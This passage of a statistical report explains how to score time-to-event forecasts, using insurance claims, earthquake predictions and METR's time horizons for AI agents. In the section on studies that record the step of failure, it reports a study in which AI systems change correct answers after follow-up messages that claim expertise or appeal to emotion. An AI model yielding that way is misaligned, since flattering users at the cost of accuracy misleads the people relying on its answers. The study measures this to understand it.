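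Hiabu and colleagues simulated six insurance portfolios 20 times each, with four years of daily data. The table shows the average error in the total number of unreported claims and the average CRPS.

| Portfolio | Count error: chain ladder | Count error: Cox | Count error: boosted trees | CRPS: Cox | CRPS: boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable mix of claims | 0.3% | 1.3% | 1.7% | 374.4 days | 374.1 days |
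| Fewer slow claims over time | 14.1% | 1.2% | 1.2% | 416.2 days | 416.6 days |
| Delays change for one type | 23.1% | 4.7% | 8.0% | 408.0 days | 407.0 days |
| Seasonal delays | 12.6% | 2.7% | 2.3% | 394.2 days | 376.8 days |
| Non-proportional hazards | 0.4% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 350.5 days | 350.2 days |
| Rental property | 14.2% | 9.4% | 10.2% | 317.8 days | 244.1 days |

Few methods outperform the chain ladder when its assumptions hold, but it does badly when the mix of claims or the reporting pattern changes. Boosted trees have the lower CRPS in five of the six portfolios, but the gap is large in only two. In the rental portfolio, their CRPS is 23% lower than the Cox model's, yet their error in the number of claims is slightly larger. The insurer's reserve depends on that number, so the CRPS alone would be a poor guide to which model to use.

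The average count errors also understate the typical size of the errors. Their standard deviations are too large for them to be averages of absolute errors, so overestimates and underestimates must have partly cancelled.

The last test used real claims from a large Danish insurer for 2012 to 2022, divided into six overlapping periods. Each period had over 100,000 claims for training and between 1,069 and 1,566 late-reported claims for testing. The Cox model had the best average CRPS, at 5.92 months, against 5.96 for the neural network and 6.01 for boosted trees. The standard deviations were about 1.3 months across only six periods, so these results don't establish a ranking.

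The graded claims are unusual for this insurer. Its mean reporting delay was about 1.6 months, so always forecasting "no delay" would give an average CRPS of about 1.6 months over all claims. On quarterly counts, the chain ladder had an error of 21.7%, and the three new models had errors of 24.0% to 24.5%. Most of the insurer's customers report quickly, which leaves little for a more detailed model of delays to improve.

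## Earthquakes: scoring forecasts of rare events

A forecast of the next large earthquake on one stretch of fault has a single outcome, which may take decades to arrive, whereas a lender can grade default forecasts on thousands of loans. The best-known case is Parkfield, a small town on the San Andreas fault in California, where earthquakes of about magnitude 6 struck in 1857, 1881, 1901, 1922, 1934 and 1966. In *The Parkfield, California, Earthquake Prediction Experiment*, Bakun and Lindh (1985) forecast the next one for the start of 1988, with a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 5.2 years. According to *Earthquake prediction lessons from Parkfield Experiment*, this was the first earthquake prediction that the US National Earthquake Prediction Evaluation Council approved. People usually summarised it as a 95% probability of an earthquake before 1993, but the earthquake came on 28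 September 2004.

### Scoring the Parkfield forecast

Bakun and Lindh published only an interval, but their method implies a full distribution. They numbered the earthquakes in order, fitted a straight line to the dates and extended it to number seven. They left out the 1934 earthquake, which came about a decade too early for the pattern, so they fitted the line to five dates. Repeating the calculation reproduces their 1988.0 ± 5.2. The implied distribution is a Student's t, a bell curve with heavier tails than the normal, with three degrees of freedom and a scale of 1.63 years.

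The earthquake had not happened when the forecast appeared in August 1985, so the scores below remove the probability it gave to earlier dates and scale up the rest. The table also scores a normal curve with the same 95% interval, and an exponential forecast whose constant hazard gives a mean of 21.9 years, the average gap between the earlier earthquakes.

| | Published forecast (Student's t) | Normal curve, same interval | Exponential, mean 21.9 years |
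|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of no earthquake by January 1993 | 3.1% | 3.6% | 71% |
| Censored log score, January 1993 | 3.5 | 3.3 | 0.3 |
| Threshold-weighted CRPS, January 1993 | 3.5 years | 3.1 years | 0.2 years |
| Log score, after the earthquake | 8.5 | 21.6 | 4.0 |
| CRPS, after the earthquake | 15.1 years | 14.7 years | 4.6 years |

In January 1993, the Student's t and normal forecasts had similar scores because both had assigned a probability of about 3% to the earthquake happening after that date. Once the earthquake happened, their log scores differed by 13, but their CRPS values were still within half a year of each other.

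The CRPS adds up F(s)² for every year of waiting. By 1993 F was already about 0.97 under both curves, so each further year added nearly a full year to the score, whatever the shape of the tail. The total is about 15 years, a little less than the 16.7 years between the central date and the earthquake. The log score depends on the density at the date of the earthquake, which was about 1 in 5,000 per year under the Student's t and 1 in 2.4 billion under the normal curve. Far from the centre, doubling the delay adds about 2.8 to the log score of this Student's t, but roughly quadruples that of a normal curve. Two forecasts that look almost the same on a graph can therefore get very different log scores when the outcome is a surprise.

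The exponential forecast assigned about 23 times as much probability to the quiet period up to 1993 as the published forecast did, and almost 100 times as much to the actual date. So one outcome can be strong evidence against a very confident forecast. This outcome doesn't establish that the hazard is constant, because many forecasts less confident than the published one would also have done fairly well.

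Bakun and Lindh wrote in a note that the significance of their interval was "extremely limited", because it rested on few dates and the normality assumption looked doubtful. The same note gives two other probabilities of an earthquake by the spring of 1993: 67% from a separate analysis and 31% from a constant hazard. These probabilities would have had log scores of 1.1 and 0.4 at that date.

Savage (1993), in *The Parkfield prediction fallacy*, made two objections to the forecast. First, a two-sided interval was wrong because everyone knew in 1985 that the earthquake had not already happened. The one-sided 95% limit fell in October 1991, so the forecast was more confident than its usual summary. Second, the forecast ignored simpler explanations that didn't require leaving out 1934. Fitting the line to all six dates, including 1934, changes the 95% interval to 1983.2 ± 16.6, raises the probability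 of no earthquake by January 1993 from 3% to 25%, and improves the log score after the earthquake from 8.5 to 5.3.

It is also uncertain whether the 2004 earthquake was the predicted event. Jackson and Kagan (2006), in *The 2004 Parkfield Earthquake, the 1985 Prediction, and Characteristic Earthquakes*, argue that it differed in character from the prediction, which they consider too vague in several respects. If it doesn't count, the forecast was still unresolved in September 2004, when its censored log score was 6.8. The forecast scores badly either way, but in a closer case the result could depend on how the event is defined.

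### Tests with forecasts fixed in advance

The Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability (CSEP), an international group of seismologists, compensates for the shortage of events by testing forecasts for many places and dates at once. *A benchmark database of ten years of prospective next-day earthquake forecasts* (Serafini, Bayona and colleagues, 2025) describes its test in California. Research groups submitted code, and a testing centre ran it every day without their involvement, using only earthquakes that had already happened. This meant nobody could adjust a forecast or choose which ones to count after seeing the outcome. Each model forecast the number of earthquakes expected over the next 24 hours for each 0.1 step in magnitude within each cell of a grid, where cells measured 0.1 degrees on a side.

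The standard score treats the number of earthquakes in each cell as a Poisson variable, the usual model for counts of independent events. If a forecast expects x earthquakes and y occur, its Poisson log score is

x − y ln x,

after dropping a term that is the same for every forecaster. A cell with a forecast of 0.001 costs 0.001 if it stays quiet and about 6.9 if an earthquake strikes. For a constant rate m over an exposure E with n events, the total is mE − n ln m. This is exactly the sum of the censored log scores for exponential waiting times, so counting events and timing them give the same result here.

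Earthquakes trigger aftershocks, so their counts aren't really Poisson. Brehmer, Kraus and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing the statistical evaluation of earthquake forecasts*, point out that the Poisson score is still suitable for grading forecasts of the expected number. If the true expected number is μ, a forecast of x has an expected score of x − μ ln x, which is lowest at x = μ whatever the distribution of the counts. The score doesn't test the rest of the distribution.

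Brehmer and colleagues compared five models for forecasting Italian earthquakes of magnitude 4 or more, using 5,514 daily forecasts. Each forecast covered the following week in 8,993 grid cells. LM and FCM are versions of ETAS, a model in which each earthquake temporarily raises the rate of others nearby. LG is a related aftershock model, and SMA and LRWA are weighted averages of those three models.

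| | Poisson log score | Quadratic score | LM's information gain per earthquake | p-value against LM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRWA | 2.69 | 0.8421 | −0.053 | 0.12 |
| LM | 2.71 | 0.8407 | – | – |
| SMA | 2.73 | 0.8437 | 0.061 | 0.27 |
| FCM | 2.80 | 0.8459 | 0.253 | 0.06 |
| LG | 3.02 | 0.8465 | 0.925 | 0.01 |

The information gain per earthquake is the total difference in Poisson log score between two models, divided by the number of earthquakes. If both models expect the same total number of earthquakes, a gain of 0.925 means that the better model's rates were about 2.5 times as high as the other's, as a geometric average, in the places and weeks where earthquakes occurred. A gain of 0.253 corresponds to a factor of 1.3.

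The quadratic score, (x − y)², is also proper for expected numbers, but it ranks LM first instead of LRWA. Brehmer and colleagues show that each score implicitly averages over users who take precautions at different expected numbers of earthquakes. The quadratic score weights all those thresholds equally, while the Poisson score gives most weight to low ones. Brehmer and colleagues prefer the Poisson score because the expected number of damaging earthquakes in any week is very small, so a useful threshold has to be low too.

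The p-values come from a Diebold–Mariano test, which adds up the scores over all cells for each day and allows for the overlap between forecasts issued on neighbouring days. Each earthquake falls in seven overlapping weeks, so the 1,834 earthquakes counted in the data represent only about 262 separate ones. CSEP's own significance test ranks the models in the same order but uses an incorrect estimate of the variance, and Brehmer and colleagues know of no setting in which its p-values are valid.

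The Poisson assumption does matter when researchers test whether a single model's numbers are plausible. *Select earthquake forecasting models demonstrate consistency with prospective decadal observations in California* (Bayona, Serafini and colleagues, 2026) tests 51,625 next-day forecasts by 27 models against 597 earthquakes of magnitude 3.95 or more. Of the 21 time-varying models for that magnitude range, only two passed a test of the total number of earthquakes that assumes Poisson counts. All but one passed when the test used a negative binomial distribution, which allows for clustering. This wider distribution is easier to satisfy, so passing is only modest evidence of skill. In one of the best results, a model forecast 254 earthquakes and 246 occurred. But every available model forecast too few earthquakes on the days when four major sequences began.

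### The parimutuel gambling score

CSEP experiments have also used a score modelled on betting, in which forecasters bet against each other with their probabilities as stakes. Let p be one forecaster's probability of an earthquake in a cell and p̄ the average over all forecasters. The forecaster receives p/p̄ − 1 if an earthquake occurs and (1 − p)/(1 − p̄) − 1 if it doesn't. Higher values of this score are better.

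Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021), in *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules*, prove that this score is improper with three or more forecasters. If the true probability is p\*, the expected reward is

(p − p̄)(p\* − p̄) / [p̄(1 − p̄)].

When the average forecast is too high, the second bracket is negative, and forecasters maximize their expected reward by reporting probabilities as far below the average as they can. Suppose the true probability is 0.001 and three forecasters report 0.001, 0.005 and 0, for an average of 0.002. The expected reward is 0.0005 for the forecaster who reports the true probability and 0.0010 for the one who reports 0. Under the log score, the forecaster who reports 0 would have an infinite loss if an earthquake occurred.

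With only two forecasters, the gambling score is proper and ranks them as the Brier score does on average. But researchers have also used it to compare each model separately with a reference model, which makes it biased again. Serafini and colleagues tested this with 10,000 cells that had a true probability of 0.001, a rival forecast of one-third the true probability and a reference forecast of five times the true probability. The gambling score favored the false forecast by a statistically clear margin 33% of the time, and almost never favored the true one by such a margin. The log score clearly favored the true forecast 30% of the time and the false one 0.05% of the time.

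The log score did not distinguish between the two forecasts in the remaining 70% of cases, and the Brier score did not in 79%. A proper score can therefore need more data than one might guess, even when ten earthquakes are expected and the forecasts differ by a factor of three, as in this example.

### How much evidence each event provides

The Poisson log score makes the required amount easy to calculate. Suppose events occur at a true rate r, a forecaster reports m, and the exposure is E. The expected number of events is rE. The expected difference in score between the forecaster and someone who reports r is

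(m − r)E − rE ln(m/r).

Dividing by rE gives the expected loss per expected event:

ln(r/m) − 1 + m/r.

The actual difference varies with the number of events. With n expected events, its standard deviation is √n × |ln(r/m)|. The table shows how many expected events are needed for the true rate to lead by 3 on average, and how many for it to lead by two standard errors on average. A lead of 3 means the data are about 20 times as likely under the true rate as under the false one.

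| Forecast rate | Expected loss per expected event | Events for an average lead of 3 | Events for two standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% too high | 0.005 | 640 | 1,650 |
| Twice the true rate | 0.31 | 10 | 20 |
| Half the true rate | 0.19 | 16 | 52 |
| One-third of the true rate | 0.43 | 7 | 26 |
| One-tenth of the true rate | 1.40 | 2 | 11 |

The fourth row is Serafini and colleagues' example. With ten expected events, the lead averages 4.3, with a standard deviation of 3.5, so most of their simulated tests were inconclusive.

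A few dozen events can be enough to detect an error of a factor of two or three in a forecast rate, but detecting small errors takes hundreds or thousands. A forecast of twice the true rate is easier to detect as wrong than a forecast of half the true rate.

If no events occur, the difference in score is (m − r)E in favour of the lower rate. Suppose the true rate is one event per century and a forecaster says one per decade. The true rate's score takes about 33 years without an event to lead by 3. If the true rate is one per thousand years and the forecast is one per century, it takes 333 years. Time without events can only count against forecasts that are too high. A forecaster who says the event is impossible has the best possible score until it happens. This is a serious limitation where events are few, as in the record of serious AI incidents.

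These figures assume independent events, but earthquakes cluster. According to Bayona and colleagues' supplementary material, California had 214 earthquakes of magnitude 3.95 or more between January 2009 and September 2010, but they fell in only 89 forecast cells. For magnitude 4.95 or more, the two test periods had seven and six earthquakes, and the models' measured gains over a simple reference model swung widely at first. By the formula above, seven independent events would be too few to distinguish forecasts that differ by a factor of two.

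A longer test may be enough when the models differ more. Iturrieta, Bayona and colleagues found in *Evaluation of a Decade-Long Prospective Earthquake Forecasting Experiment in Italy* that the ranking of models stayed stable over time, and they suggest that ten years of Italian data can separate good forecasts from poor ones. That conclusion concerns performance across the whole country, because pooling thousands of cells shows which model is better on average but gives little evidence about whether its rate for a particular fault is right.

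### Grading only the disasters

The public usually pays attention to earthquake forecasts only after an earthquake. In April 2009, an earthquake at L'Aquila in Italy killed 309 people. A court later convicted six scientists and a government official of manslaughter over the lack of a warning, but Italy's supreme court acquitted the scientists in 2015. Lerch and colleagues use the case to introduce the forecaster's dilemma, in which always predicting catastrophe becomes a worthwhile strategy if people judge forecasts only when a catastrophe has occurred.

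Serafini and colleagues cite an estimated probability of about 0.001 for a large earthquake near L'Aquila in the days before it struck. Suppose this estimate was right, and one of 1,000 such situations ends in an earthquake. A forecaster who reports this probability every time gets a log score, where lower is better, of 6.9 for the earthquake and 0.001 for each quiet case, or 7.9 in total. A forecaster who says 50% every time scores only 0.7 for the earthquake, but 693 in total. A grader who looked only at the earthquake would prefer the second forecaster.

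The same thing happens when forecasts give expected numbers of earthquakes. If a grader keeps only the cells with exactly one earthquake, the Poisson log score for a forecast of x earthquakes is x − ln x, which is lowest at x = 1. The best strategy is then to forecast one earthquake in every cell, or 8,993 per week in the Italian test.

Grading forecasts only on severe events is the same error as grading only the products that fail before the cut-off, except that cases are selected by severity instead of time. The error also affects single-number forecasts, and Lerch and colleagues see no obvious way to fix the evaluation of those. Forecasts that give a full distribution can be graded with a proper weighted score.

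Such a score can work like the CRPS with a cut-off, but keep the upper end of the distribution instead of the lower. For earthquake magnitudes, the integral could cover only thresholds above 6. The score would still count a magnitude 5 earthquake as an event that didn't reach 6, and would penalize a forecaster who had predicted a 7.

### What scores can't tell about the tail

The main reason to weight a score is that the user cares more about some errors than others. Weighting doesn't add data about extremes, and it can discard useful information about the rest of the distribution. Lerch and colleagues note that for this reason, by a classical result in statistics called the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the ordinary log score is better for testing which of two forecasts is right.

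Brehmer and Strokorb (2019) prove in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* that proper scores can miss arbitrarily large differences in the tail, and no choice of weights removes this limit. They study measures of how quickly the probability of increasingly extreme outcomes falls. When two distributions are mixed, such a measure takes the value of the heavier tail, however small that distribution's share.

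The log score shows how this can happen. Let f be the true density, and suppose a forecaster reports (1 − ε)f + εh, where h is any other density and ε is small. The reported density is never below (1 − ε)f, so its log score is worse than that of f by at most −ln(1 − ε), which is about ε. If we mix forecast A, which has a mean wait of 2 years, with 0.1% of a distribution whose mean is infinite, the mixture also has an infinite mean, but its expected log score is worse by at most about 0.001 per event. It would take at least about 3,000 events for forecast A's expected lead in total log score to reach 3.

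This result concerns the behaviour of the tail in the limit. With enough data, a proper score can still test a definite claim, such as the probability of exceeding a given magnitude, but data on large earthquakes are usually too scarce. Under the Gutenberg–Richter law, an empirical rule, earthquakes typically become about ten times rarer with each extra unit of magnitude. About one in 10,000 earthquakes of magnitude 3.95 or more would then reach 7.95. If a forecaster halves that probability and gets everything else right, the true forecast would need about 155,000 earthquakes, including about 16 of magnitude 7.95 or more, to lead by 3 on average. At the rate in the California test, that would take almost 3,000 years.

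A simulation-based model may simulate the coming month many times and use the share of runs with each number of earthquakes as the probability of that number. If more earthquakes occur than in any run, the estimated probability is zero and the log score is infinite. *Design and Implementation of a 25-Yr Pseudoprospective Earthquake Forecasting Experiment in China* (2025) compares three responses: extending the tail with a power law, assigning a fixed small probability, and leaving out the infinite term. The choice can significantly change the measured advantage of one model over another. Leaving out the term is the hardest to defend because it removes the penalty where the forecast failed worst.

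Allen, Koh and colleagues (2025) show in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* that weighted scores have the same limitation in the tail, and that using a collection of scores doesn't avoid it. They propose checking the tail directly by asking two questions about outcomes above a high threshold t.

- Occurrence: do outcomes exceed t as often as the forecasts imply? If the forecast probabilities add up to 20 exceedances and only 10 occur, the ratio is 0.5 instead of 1.
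- Severity: when an outcome does exceed t, is the size of the excess consistent with the forecast? The grader takes each forecast's distribution above t, scales it up to a total of one and finds where the outcome falls in it. Over many exceedances, 10% should fall in the lowest tenth, 10% in the next tenth, and so on.

A forecast can pass one check and fail the other. A forecaster who gives every magnitude above 6 half its true probability gets the relative sizes right and passes the severity check, but the occurrence ratio is 2. Allen and colleagues also construct a forecaster who predicts the right number of exceedances overall but assigns the heavy tails to the wrong cases. This forecaster passes the occurrence check but fails the severity check, because the outcomes above the threshold are far larger than the individual forecasts imply.

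Tail calibration checks can show what is wrong with a forecast's tail, such as being too light, which an average score doesn't reveal. They don't rank forecasters, since a forecast that ignores all current information can still be calibrated. They also need outcomes above the threshold. Tail calibration is defined for thresholds that approach the largest possible outcome, but with real data a grader has to stop at a threshold that a reasonable number of outcomes still exceed. Above that threshold, confidence in a forecast has to come from the physical or statistical model behind it.

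## AI agents failing on long tasks

AI agents fail far more often than large earthquakes strike, and researchers can test them in large numbers, but the usual data don't record when during a task an agent went wrong. The best-known data come from METR, a research non-profit that gives agents tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A program marks each attempt as a success or a failure, and METR estimates how long each task takes a skilled person. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which METR predicts the agent will succeed half the time.

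METR estimated a time horizon of 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year later. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long the agent works, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that horizons had been doubling about every seven months. By May 2026, when METR added Claude Mythos Preview, the strongest agents were close to the limit of what the test could measure. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

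### Pass or fail instead of a failure time

Let T be the point in a task, measured in human minutes, at which an agent makes a mistake it never repairs. The agent succeeds on a task of length t if T is later than t, so we can read the success rate as a function of task length as a survival function, S(t).

A lender knows the month in which each borrower defaulted, but METR's data contain no such date. A success on a four-hour task means that T is more than 240 minutes. A failure means that T is 240 minutes or less, whether the agent went wrong in the first minute or the last. Statisticians call these current status data. The log score for one attempt is

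- −ln S(t) after a success
- −ln(1 − S(t)) after a failure.

A success is scored the same way as a censored case. For a failure, the score uses the probability of failing by t instead of the density at the moment of failure, because nobody observed that moment. This is the ordinary log score for a yes-or-no question, and the Brier score works in the same way. Both are strictly proper for S(t), and neither needs weights for missing outcomes, because every attempt ends in a pass or a fail. However, they test the curve only at the task lengths in the test.

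### A 60-minute horizon and a four-hour task

The constant-hazard model in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* makes the horizon h a half-life:

S(t) = 2^(−t/h).

METR instead fits a logistic curve to the logarithm of task length, which gives a log-logistic survival function:

S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

The slope β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or 0.32, times the 50% horizon under the exponential. Under the log-logistic, the ratio is (1/4)^(1/β), which is 0.25 for a slope of 1. METR estimated an 80% horizon of 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, about 0.25 times its 50% horizon, and Ord considered the difference from 0.32 within the margin of error.

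Suppose that an agent has a 60-minute horizon. The table compares the exponential with a log-logistic of slope 1.

| | 15-minute task | 240-minute task | 960-minute task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success, exponential | 84% | 6.25% | 0.0015% |
| Chance of success, log-logistic | 80% | 20% | 5.9% |
| Log score after a success, exponential | 0.17 | 2.77 | 11.09 |
| Log score after a success, log-logistic | 0.22 | 1.61 | 2.83 |
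| Log score after a failure, exponential | 1.84 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Log score after a failure, log-logistic | 1.61 | 0.22 | 0.06 |

On the four-hour task, the log-logistic scores better if the agent succeeds, and the exponential if it fails. If the log-logistic is right, its average lead would reach two standard errors after about 100 independent four-hour tasks. If the exponential is right, its lead would reach that level after about 71. With 15-minute tasks, where the two curves are only four percentage points apart, it would take about 1,400 tasks for the log-logistic's lead to reach two standard errors if the log-logistic is right.

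METR had far fewer long tasks than that. According to *How to game the METR plot*, its original data had only 14 tasks that take people between one and four hours. Repeating each task several times helps less than adding new ones, because an agent tends to get the same result each time it attempts a task.

A single success on a 16-hour task would be much stronger evidence, since it is almost 3,900 times as likely under the log-logistic as under the exponential. But if the task actually takes a person four hours, the success is only 3.2 times as likely.

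Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which lets the hazard rise or fall steadily, and compared it with the log-logistic on a standard measure of fit. Each curve fit better for seven AI systems. The Weibull's estimated hazard fell with task length for every system, which persuaded Ord to give up the assumption of a constant hazard. But Hamilton fitted and compared the curves on the same data, so the comparison doesn't show how well either would predict results on new tasks.

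The Weibull and log-logistic curves agree near the 50% horizon and diverge at high reliability. Ord notes in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that the 99% horizon is 20 times shorter under the Weibull, and that the data don't show which curve is right. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks at each length. An agent that succeeds 99% of the time would fail only about three of them, so a few broken tasks could ruin the estimate.

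### Scores on tasks left out of the fit

METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) compared how well about a dozen curves predict AI systems' results on new tasks. METR's tasks fall into about 80 families of similar tasks. For each family and AI system, METR fitted the curves without that family, then used them to predict the system's results on it. A logistic curve with the same slope for every system did best on both the log score and squared error. The Weibull, the ordinary logistic and several others did about equally well.

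METR didn't include Ord's exponential. It has one parameter per AI system, like the winning curve, so its simplicity needn't be a handicap.

The log score's heavy penalty for surprises also affects the fitted curves. A few failures on very easy tasks make the best-fitting curve shallower, which raises the estimated 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon. When METR changed all of Claude Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, its estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change improved its record.

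Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, carried out a fuller comparison with 228 tasks from 79 families and 26 AI systems. They considered four models:

- METR's original logistic, with a separate horizon and slope for each AI system.
- The logistic with a shared slope, which they used as the baseline.
- Model 1, which replaces the straight line in log time with a flexible curve shared by all the systems. The curve can bend, but difficulty never falls as human time rises.
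- Model 2, which also gives each task its own difficulty. This depends on the task's human time, its family and a random part. The model allows for repeated attempts by the same system on the same task to have similar results.

They divided the families into five groups and predicted each group with models fitted to the other four. Besides the log score and the Brier score, they used elementary scores, which measure the accuracy of the horizons directly. At the 50% level, the penalty is 0.5 for each failure on a task shorter than the system's 50% horizon and for each success on a longer task. At the 80% level, the penalty is 0.8 for each failure on a task shorter than the 80% horizon and 0.2 for each success on a longer one. Every proper score for yes-or-no outcomes is a weighted mixture of such scores at different levels.

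Nguyen and Fithian calculated these four scores with three sets of weights. One gives tasks equal weight, one gives task families equal weight, and one is a compromise between the two. Models 1 and 2 had better average scores than the baseline on all 12 resulting measures, and the baseline beat METR's original logistic on 11 of them.

The 12 measures all use the same attempts, so they don't provide 12 independent pieces of evidence. The paper plots the differences in log and Brier score with 80% and 95% intervals and treats the 79 families as the independent units, since tasks within a family tend to succeed or fail together. Even real improvements look small on these scores. If an agent's true chance of success is 60%, a forecast of 50% scores only 0.01 worse than a forecast of 60% in expected Brier score and 0.02 worse in expected log score.

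Nguyen and Fithian also compared the models for each AI system separately. Most of the intervals from these comparisons include zero, so the evidence for the new models comes from the pooled results. Much of the gain comes from six systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. For the strongest systems, the three fitted curves are nearly the same. The new models do better at almost every probability level above 40%, but their advantage is less clear at lower levels, where the scores depend more on tasks that an agent will probably fail.

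The six systems benefited because task difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. A straight line in log time can't fit this flat stretch. The flat stretch also makes moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Methods with similar scores can still give different horizons. For Claude Opus 4.6, METR found that 50% horizons differed by a factor of about 1.5 across reasonable methods, and 80% horizons by a factor of 2. METR considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in each direction.

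### Is human time a real clock?

METR usually estimates a task's length as the geometric mean of the times of people who completed it. If two people finish in one hour and two hours and a third gives up after eight, the estimate is about 1.4 hours. Leaving out the third person is the familiar mistake of dropping unfinished cases. METR acknowledges that survival analysis would give longer estimates, but it left out failed attempts because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task.

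The task times are also noisy. METR estimates that 80% of individual human times are within a factor of about three of a task's true length. Where METR has no human time, it uses an expert's estimate, and 80% of those are within a factor of four. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports measured times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more. The longest estimates are probably too long on average, because extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. Correcting for the noise might cut Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 25% to 40%, although METR considers this very uncertain.

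A deeper problem is that no agent is observed as human time passes. METR compares success on different tasks of different lengths, which is why Zhao objects that a mixture of constant hazards could produce the same curve as a declining one. For example, if the tasks' hazards follow an exponential distribution with mean 1/h, the average success curve is exactly

1 / (1 + t/h),

the log-logistic with slope 1. The log-logistic could therefore score better than the exponential on METR's data even if Ord's original model were right for every task.

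Repeated attempts provide some of the missing information. In the example with a 60-minute horizon, the log-logistic gives an average success rate of 20% on four-hour tasks. Two independent attempts at the same task would both succeed 4% of the time if all of those tasks were equally hard. They would both succeed 11% of the time if the tasks have different constant hazards, as in the mixture above, because the easier tasks account for most of the successes. In Zhao's model, a rate above 11% implies that the hazard rises as a task goes on.

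The agents METR tests usually get the same result each time they attempt a given task. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. In 83% of the sets of repeated attempts, the attempts all succeeded or all failed. Nguyen and Fithian calculated that this figure would be about 60% if attempts were independent given the baseline's success rates. Zhao found no evidence in METR's data that the hazard declines within a task. For the five strongest agents in the older data set, the estimates suggested that it rises.

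That conclusion holds only if the first hour of a four-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao tested this kind of assumption with chains of simple arithmetic, in which a 24-step problem was the first half of a 48-step problem. The language model Qwen3-8B attempted 100 problems eight times at each length. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 attempts at the short version and 573 of 800 at the long one. A second model also did worse on the shared steps when the problem was longer. The largest cause seemed to be the longer lists of numbers in the prompt.

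These were arithmetic problems rather than agent tasks, so the result may not carry over to METR's data. But it shows that a longer task can make the same early steps harder. Zhao proves that pass-or-fail results usually aren't enough to detect this, and recommends recording whether each attempt is still correct at a fixed checkpoint.

The log and Brier scores remain valid in any case, because they only require S(t) to be the probability of success on a task of length t. They can show that a curve predicts success well, but not that its hazard describes what happens during a task.

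### Studies that record the step of failure

Some researchers do observe when a failure happens. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* offered agents a small reward at each of 20 steps, or a larger one if they waited until the end. Of 84,540 agents, 14,025 took the small reward early. The paper modelled the hazard at each step with a logistic regression. If an agent takes the reward at step t, its log score is

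−ln hₜ − ln(1 − h₁) − … − ln(1 − hₜ₋₁).

This is the censored log score for discrete steps, and an agent that waits until the end contributes only the waiting terms. The paper uses the fitted hazards to compare AI systems and experimental conditions rather than to forecast new runs.

Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025), in *Time-To-Inconsistency*, scored predictions on new conversations. They asked nine AI systems 700 questions and kept the conversations that began with a correct answer. They then sent up to eight follow-up messages meant to make the system change its answer, for example by claiming expertise or appealing to emotion. The event was the first wrong answer, and conversations without one were censored after the eighth message. Li and colleagues fitted their models to 80% of the conversations and tested them on the rest.

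| | Integrated Brier score | Concordance |
|---|---|---|
| Cox model | 0.344 | 0.861 |
| Weibull model | 0.180 | 0.874 |
| Weibull model with effects that differ between AI systems | 0.175 | 0.869 |
| Random survival forest | 0.190 | 0.845 |

The Cox model ranked conversations almost as well as the Weibull models, but its Brier score was worse than that of always forecasting 50%, so it is a poor benchmark. A more useful benchmark would use each AI system's average survival curve as the forecast for all of its conversations.

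The test is also easier than Nguyen and Fithian's. All nine systems received the same questions, and Li and colleagues split the data by conversation, so a question could appear in both the training and test data. The inputs include the total change in meaning between successive user messages, which can only grow as a conversation continues. If they calculated this total up to the first wrong answer, it partly reveals how long the conversation lasted. A forecaster at the start of a conversation wouldn't have that information.

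### From test tasks to real work

A good score on METR's tasks shows that a curve predicts success on similar tasks, but real work differs from them. METR describes its tasks as much cleaner than most paid work, with clear instructions and results that a program can check. In its earlier research, agents did worse on messier tasks, and their measured performance dropped substantially when METR graded the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic checks. Human completion times would also differ on real work, because someone who already knows a project can often finish a task faster than the outsiders METR hires.

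The type of work matters even more. METR found that time horizons for mathematics were similar to those for software, but horizons for visual computer-use tasks were 40 to 100 times shorter. An agent with a two-hour horizon on software tasks might therefore have a horizon of one to three minutes on visual ones. The software curve would then greatly overestimate the agent's chance of success on a 10-minute visual task, even if the curve had scored well on software tasks.

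Even within METR's tests, the results depend on the mix of tasks. Leaving out the public tasks, about 15% of the total, reduces Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to just over 7. METR traced the difference mainly to a few research tasks on which the system did unusually well, and found no sign in simple checks that it had memorised them. A proper score doesn't solve this problem, because the best forecast for one mix of tasks can be wrong for another.

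METR's tests also contain no tasks longer than 30 hours, so forecasts for projects that would take a person weeks have to extrapolate beyond the data. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to expect difficulty to keep rising with human time in the same way.

A company could test the forecasts on its own work. It would select tasks at random, estimate how long each would take a person, and record a probability of success before the agent starts. Someone who hadn't seen the forecast would then judge the result. The company would have to count every selected task, including those that the agent abandoned or needed a person's help to finish. Reports of failures in deployed systems can't replace such a test, because they rarely include the number of similar tasks that succeeded.

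## Serious AI incidents

When companies test or deploy AI systems themselves, outsiders learn of only some failures, often months later. To score a forecast of the time to the next serious incident, a grader has to decide what counts as an incident, which date to use and how to measure exposure.

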